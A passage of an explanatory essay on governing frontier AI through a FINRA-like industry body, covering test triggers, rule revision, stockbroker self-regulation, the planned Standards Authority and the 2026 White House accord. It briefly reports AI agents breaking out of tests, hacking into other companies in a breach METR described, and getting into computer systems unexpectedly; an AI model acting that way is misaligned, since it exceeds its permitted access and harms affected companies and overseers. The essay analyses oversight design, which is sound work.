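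Among other things, the model leaves out that companies can forgive a breach and may fear that cheating will cause an accident that hurts them as well. The 30% figure is only an illustration, and no developer's lead has yet ended the contest. But a company's decision depends on how likely its executives think such a lead is. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which suggests that the fear of falling behind matters even to a company that cares about safety. An agreement to slow development could make a permanent lead less likely, but it would carry the most legal risk.

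### Ways to revise rules faster

Capability triggers, which companies already use in their safety frameworks, would also work in a shared rule. In an example from Thomas, a high score on a test of biological risk would require the developer to run further tests, and bad results could block the release. The rule could stay the same from one model to the next, but someone would still have to keep the test useful.

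Many proposals apply rules to models whose training computation exceeds a set limit, because computation is easier to measure than capability. But a fixed limit goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, and would fall below a limit of 10^26. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to revise such limits at least once a year and, in one case, as often as every couple of months.

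A trigger also has to leave enough time for the step it sets off. Suppose a high score on a quick test leads to a six-month trial with volunteers, and the ability grows 2.8-fold in that time. The quick test should then trigger the trial at about a third of the dangerous level. Few dangerous abilities are as easy to measure as task length, but a slow trial clearly needs an early trigger.

People disagree about what should happen while the trial is running. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify stopping work on it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty on AI, think developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe. A developer might release two more models before the trial ends if the body waits for proof of danger. Requiring evidence of safety makes the developer wait, which gives it a reason to pay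 for faster trials. But the UK AI Security Institute says current tests can't certify a system as safe, so a body that insisted on proof of safety would have to block every release. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a limited release with strong safeguards until the results arrive.

Expiry dates force a body to look at its rules again. ISO's committees must review the first edition of a standard within five years, and can then confirm it for up to 12 more years. They can choose earlier dates, and an AI body should, since five years would contain 15 doublings at the current rate. But if a rule lapses on its expiry date, members who dislike it only have to block its renewal. The body could avoid this by keeping the duty in force and letting only the test expire. After 12 months, for example, a low score on the old test might no longer count as evidence that a model is safe. Members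 that wanted to release new models would then have a reason to agree on a better test.

Interim rules can fill a gap while a committee works on something more permanent. When the market urgently needs a rule, ISO and the IEC can publish a provisional document after a single eight-week ballot that requires only a simple majority. The committee must replace or withdraw the document within six years. The document can't conflict with an existing international standard, so this procedure is useful for addressing a new risk but not for replacing a rule that no longer works.

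A permanent team that maintains the tests would probably help most with obsolete rules, because tests go out of date much faster than the requirement to run them. ISO and the IEC can already appoint a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes. An AI body could employ a team to write new problems, correct faulty ones, and run old and new tests side by side to compare their scores.

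The team would need permission to change a test without reopening the whole rule. At FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the government then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months. Thomas suggests that an AI body could update its benchmarks through the same faster procedure.

But a change that looks minor can have a large effect. In the earlier example of volunteers doing laboratory work, replacing a 2021 baseline with a 2023 one brought a model below the threshold. The team could therefore be allowed to make a test stricter immediately, but would have to use the slow procedure to make it more lenient. Since a stricter test might shut out a competitor, the stricter version should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless people who don't work for any developer confirm it.

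A permanent team could also make cheating less attractive. If it worked inside the companies, it might notice a breach before the next model came out. In the two-company example, finding a breach after one round instead of two makes compliance worthwhile again when cheating pays $5bn.

**Revision after incidents** can be very fast, because an accident shows everyone what went wrong. In April 2018, a fan blade broke in the engine of a Southwest Airlines plane, and a passenger died. Three days later, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to inspect the most heavily used blades in engines of that type within 20 days. An AI body could require its members to check their systems whenever one company's agents break out of a test, and could decide within a month whether to change the rule. METR published its account of the Hugging Face breach about six weeks after the attack, so such a deadline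 seems realistic for at least a first decision.

The body should count near misses as incidents, since they provide much of the same information with less harm. Learning from incidents works best for dangers that cause small accidents before large ones. Developers got this kind of early warning when agents hacked into other companies, but they might not get one from a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

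## What changes when government stands behind the body?

Even if an AI body kept its tests up to date and looked hard for breaches, a developer could still quit. A government can prevent this by making membership compulsory. It can also threaten to do the body's work itself if the body is too lenient.

### Just enough enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) studies this threat with a model of stockbrokers. In the model, an industry body that aims to make its members as well off as possible decides how often to investigate brokers for fraud and how severely to punish them. It investigates less often than the brokers' clients would like.

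A simplified example with invented numbers shows why even honest brokers want lax enforcement. A client's investment earns $100, but only the broker knows it. A broker who claims it earned nothing can keep the $100 unless the body investigates. If it does, the broker has to return the money and pay a $100 fine. If the body investigates 30% of such claims, cheating earns the broker $40 on average, so the client has to offer a fee of at least $40 to keep the broker honest. If the body investigated 45% of claims, a $10 fee would be enough. Competition can't push fees below these levels, because a client who paid less would get cheated. Lax enforcement therefore raises every broker's income, even if nobody cheats.

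Now suppose the government could run its own investigations at a cost of $20 per client, often enough to make cheating unprofitable. A government that cares only about clients should step in whenever they pay more than $20 for honesty. The body can keep the government out by investigating 40% of claims, which lowers the fee to $20. If government investigations cost $60 per client, the body could investigate only 20% of claims, and brokers would earn $60.

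DeMarzo and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that the body enforces just enough to keep the government out. Clients are better protected if the government could investigate cheaply, even though it may never have to. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) tested the theory's predictions in a laboratory experiment, and they held up. The model leaves out that real associations can lobby for cuts to the agency's budget.

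Clients can also discipline brokers by leaving those who get bad results. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), a later paper by the same economists, warns that if a body's investigations replace this pressure, brokers may gain while clients lose. A bank might similarly stop testing an AI model itself once the model had an industry certificate.

The model fits AI imperfectly because the people harmed in it are customers. If a stockbrokers' body were lax enough, clients would stop hiring brokers, which limits how lax it can be. People who might die in an AI-assisted epidemic can't take their business elsewhere, so keeping an AI body strict depends more on the government's threat.

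### How FINRA works

The planned AI body is supposed to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. Expelling a firm therefore usually ends its brokerage business, whereas a chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep making chemicals.

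FINRA writes its own rules, but most of them need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises it. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules. FINRA's examiners inspect every firm at least once every four years, and risky firms more often. If they find a breach, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57m for misleading customers, approving unsuitable customers for risky trades, and suffering long outages. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

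Fees based on members' income, staff and trading cover most of FINRA's annual budget of more than $1bn. But members don't control its board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

FINRA gained some of these powers over time. Congress authorised its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, in 1938. Membership was voluntary at first, but the law let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after gaps in self-regulation had become apparent. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

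### Has FINRA protected investors?

The predecessor's worst failure happened while the SEC was supervising it. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the NASDAQ market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares in their study. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which benefited the dealers. In 1996, the SEC censured the association for policing its members too weakly, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100m on enforcement over five years. The SEC made the association stricter only after two outsiders had used public price data to expose the problem.

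Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public register to study about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulator's penalty or a settled complaint from a customer. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

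FINRA evidently let many repeat offenders keep working, although settling a complaint doesn't prove that an adviser did anything wrong. It also let brokers ask to have complaints removed from the public register. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in 2021 that brokers who got complaints removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. FINRA has since tightened the removal procedure, and can now make firms with especially bad records set money aside.

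These studies can't show whether investors would be better off without FINRA, because almost every American broker has to belong to it. The best comparison is probably with investment advisers, whom the SEC or state governments supervise directly. In 2010, the SEC examined about 9% of the advisers it supervised, while roughly half of brokerage firms were examined each year. The industry seems to fund more inspections than Congress will, though they aren't necessarily better.

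A government agency can also miss what a self-regulatory body misses. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business and received several detailed warnings, but still failed to uncover the fraud.

### Can a private body put a company out of business?

Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that specialised in cheap and risky shares, began charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. In 2022, a FINRA panel decided to expel Alpine and ordered it to stop various practices. FINRA later accused Alpine of ignoring the order and began a faster expulsion procedure, so Alpine sued.

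In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can hand to private organisations, and an immediate expulsion could ruin Alpine before any government official had looked at the case. The court let FINRA continue its proceedings in the meantime, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

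Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further than the court by arguing that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. (Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets.) Thomas thinks careful drafting can solve the problem. The government would have to approve an AI body's rules, and some courts have indicated that it must also be able to edit them. In 2022, a court ruled against the original arrangement for horse racing's new private regulator, and Congress responded weeks later by giving the Federal Trade Commission more power over the regulator's rules.

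The Alpine ruling could matter in an AI emergency. If a body with legal powers ordered a developer to shut down its main model, the developer might argue in court, as Alpine did, that it would go bankrupt before any official reviewed the order. Thomas would leave such suspensions to the supervising agency, which would then need staff who could judge the evidence within days, or it would act on the body's warning too late.

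A voluntary body mostly avoids this constitutional problem because it has no government power to misuse. But for the same reason, it can't stop a developer that refuses to cooperate.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

The American government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, then put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to Thomas, the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and neither side seemed happy with this improvised approach. The same month, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance. Google's plan used the FINRA structure, which Thomas had proposed for AI in April.

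On 14 July, Demis Hassabis published a proposal for a federally supervised standards body, which he wanted to start work before the end of the year. It would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, 2026). Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind and says he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

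Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The report, republished by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan. All of this came from sources who stayed anonymous because the plan was not public.

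*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says that officials had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the same reporting, says the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find an industry consensus before the government got involved.

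OpenAI's public confirmation on 15 September is the strongest evidence that the three companies have their own plan. The name "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" and nearly all the details, including the launch date and the lack of government oversight, come from unnamed sources in The Information's 24 September report.

The working group had considered two former White House officials for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the science office under Joe Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group hadn't yet contacted some of these people, according to 李, so the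 list shows the kind of leader the companies wanted but not who would accept. Christiano's expertise would be useful, but he should probably stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

The authority would decide which models need evaluation. Sources didn't expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch or named a chief executive.

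### FINRA and the planned authority compared

| Function | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members | Federal law makes firms join | Terms undecided, with no law to make developers join |
| Writing rules | FINRA drafts them, and the SEC approves most of them and can change them | Would set standards for testing and incident reports, and define what voluntary commitments mean in practice |
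| Checking | FINRA's own examiners inspect firms | Would support outside testers and set qualifications for auditors; testing of its own undecided |
| Punishing | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Hearing appeals | FINRA, then the SEC and a federal court | Not announced |
| Raising money | Fees on members' income, staff and trading | Not announced |
| Choosing a board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Only possible chairs reported |

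The authority's plans are most detailed on writing rules, which the Frontier Model Forum already comes close to doing, and least detailed on punishing breaches. Lawfare points out that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and the new body would lack them too. Defining what a commitment means could still be valuable. If the authority decided which test results count as a "significant" increase in risk, members would find it harder to interpret the word in their own favour.

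The undecided question about testing depends partly on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Asianet Newsable reports that some members of the working group want the authority to run additional tests because they doubt CAISI has the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If they are right, the government couldn't easily replace the authority. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, a self-regulatory body can enforce its rules least strictly when the government can't easily take over its work. More money for CAISI could therefore improve the private body's enforcement, even if CAISI never replaced the body's tests.

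Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government. Such a relationship could give developers some incentive to follow the body's standards without a new law. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that follow these standards, once CAISI has approved them. A developer that earns $200m a year from the government would then lose that revenue if it quit the body. But this wouldn't have much effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers, and the government might make exceptions for a model it badly wanted.

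Thomas's full version would need a law. The supervising agency could ask the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. This would write the threat from the stockbroker model into law. It would also avoid a weakness in electricity regulation, where the government can order the industry's reliability body to propose a standard but can't punish an inadequate answer.

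The agency could misuse this power. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will be under political control. Thomas would therefore protect the body's board from dismissal by the president, and require the agency to give reasons for its rules and defend them in court.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about the authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce these promises.

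The voluntary accord on AI standards between President Trump and AI company leaders is closer to a set of parallel promises than to a self-regulatory body. Under the announced terms, each company sets up its own controls, picks its own auditor and reports to its own board. Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the terms gives Google the right to inspect Meta, for example.

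The agreement has deadlines, which most of the earlier pledges lacked. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and would announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, CNA (2026) reports.

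Outsiders can easily check whether a company has met some requirements, such as hiring an auditor. They will learn much less if the auditor's findings stay private or the company decides what the auditor may see. A developer could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly auditor in December and holding one board meeting in January.

The government may have some power over the signatories even though their commitments are voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated companies' false promises to consumers as deceptive, especially promises about privacy. It might apply the same reasoning to a developer that advertised audits and then didn't carry them out. However, when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Commission.

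The accord's main advantage over the planned authority is that Meta and Nvidia signed it. If the authority wrote detailed standards for auditors and the White House asked all the signatories to use them, the two arrangements could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Meta would probably object to this.

### State laws and outside verifiers

A state can also enforce rules that companies write for themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine these developers up to $1m per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. Developers can still weaken their frameworks, but they must publish and explain the changes.

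An earlier version of California's act would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the act. As a result, the state may have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the developer's own statements to discover a breach.

Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, another California bill, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI developers and models. An organisation would have to submit a plan for dealing with serious risks, show that it was independent of the industry, monitor the companies it certified, and withdraw certificates when necessary. The attorney general could end its designation if its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence.

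Certification would be voluntary under this version, but a certified developer would have a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar system, called a regulatory market, in which government-supervised private regulators compete to oversee companies. Competition could encourage the regulators to invent better tests.

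Protecting certified developers from liability could encourage verifiers to be lenient. Suppose a certificate saves a developer $50m in expected damages. One verifier charges $5m and fails half of all models, while another charges $8m and fails one in twenty. The developer gains $20m on average from the strict verifier and $39.5m from the lenient one, so it would pay the higher fee. To prevent this, the attorney general would have to notice that the second verifier's tests were too easy, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply.

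The Dispatch raises the related objection that private governance attracts developers mainly by offering legal protection, so the scheme depends on ordinary liability law being bad enough that they want to escape it. If courts treated careful developers reasonably, certificates would be worth less. And if a certified model hurts someone, the defence may leave the victim to bear the loss from the verifier's mistake.

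### Sooner than a law, or instead of one?

The best argument for industry rules is that they can arrive before public ones. Only about six months separate Hassabis's essay from the authority's planned launch, and the accord's first deadline came three months after signing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that an industry-funded body can pay for evaluators and equipment without waiting for Congress. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost roughly $1m a year each. Congress could in theory let an agency pay that much, but he thinks it never would.

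*Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies easier to challenge, so the United States will have to rely heavily on self-regulation in the near term. The prediction may be right, but it's a poor sign for the quality of that self-regulation, because the industry needs to offer less enforcement when it's harder for an agency to step in.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns that self-regulatory bodies can be only one part of AI regulation. Steele is especially concerned about arrangements that benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. More than 20 countries and the European Union went further in September, calling for binding government oversight to replace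 corporate self-regulation, according to *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* in The Straits Times.

An industry body could displace a law in several ways. Legislators might decide the problem is under control, or companies might cite the body's rules as a reason to override stricter state laws. Experts who might have worked for a public agency could take better-paid jobs at the industry body. The Dispatch adds that giving up on public institutions could become self-fulfilling, because nobody would bother to improve them.

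There are signs of this around the White House accord. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI. But Duball reports that Congress was already at an impasse and Trump opposed federal legislation, so the accord probably didn't replace a law that was about to pass.

Stockbroking is a more hopeful example, since the SEC gained power over the industry's own body instead of giving way to it. The SEC had a private body to supervise, and each scandal gave it a reason to supervise more closely. But this took decades, and the SEC existed before the brokers' association did, whereas AI developers would set up their body before any agency had clear legal power over it. A sunset clause might help by barring companies from citing the body's standards to regulators or courts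 after, say, two years unless a public agency had reviewed them.

### What the Council on Foreign Relations authors would build

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom have worked on AI at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, accept that a FINRA-like body could work. But they think its success depends on details that current proposals leave open. They mainly recommend separating three jobs that the planned authority might combine.

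| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | A neutral standards group | Nobody connected with the AI industry |
| Building shared testing equipment | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluating models | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with a civil rights group | AI companies, under long agreements that also guarantee access to models |

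This would make it harder for a developer to influence the definition of safety by threatening to withdraw its funding. Thomas disagrees about where the expertise should come from. He would give industry representatives a minority of board seats and have engineers on loan from the companies help draft the rules. Most of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers, so a standards group that didn't work closely with them might write rules that are easy to evade. Developers could give evidence in public without having a vote.

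Neutral money may also be hard to find. Charities could pay for a small group of rule writers, but probably not for hundreds of engineers. For the body as a whole, Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If those customers spent $500bn a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $250m, enough for 150 engineers at $1m each and $100m of testing. The money would still come from the industry, but no single developer could withdraw it.

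Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one version of a model, because models change between tests. This makes sense, but Responsible Care auditors also certified management systems, and the chemical companies' emissions didn't clearly fall. An AI body should base its certificate partly on surprise tests of whichever model the company is running that day.

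National security creates a problem that FINRA never had. A list of ways a new model could help someone attack a power station would be extremely valuable to foreign spies, as would access to every developer's unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing general ratings, giving detailed findings only to the developer, and classifying the most dangerous details. They would settle these categories before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. A small group with security clearances could tell testers about real threats without letting intelligence agencies write the tests.

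They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for research on harms such as loss of privacy. American companies may need this to sell their models abroad, since regulators in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to trust a certificate from an American industry body. But these members would also need access to the evidence, and security rules might keep foreign officials out of the most important discussions.

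The easiest advice for the planned authority to follow is to combine funding and access in the same contract. Before the launch, each founder could commit to several years of payments and to letting evaluators test both its internal and public models. A developer that later disliked a result would have to break the contract to shut the evaluators out, and the evaluators could sue without waiting for Congress to act.
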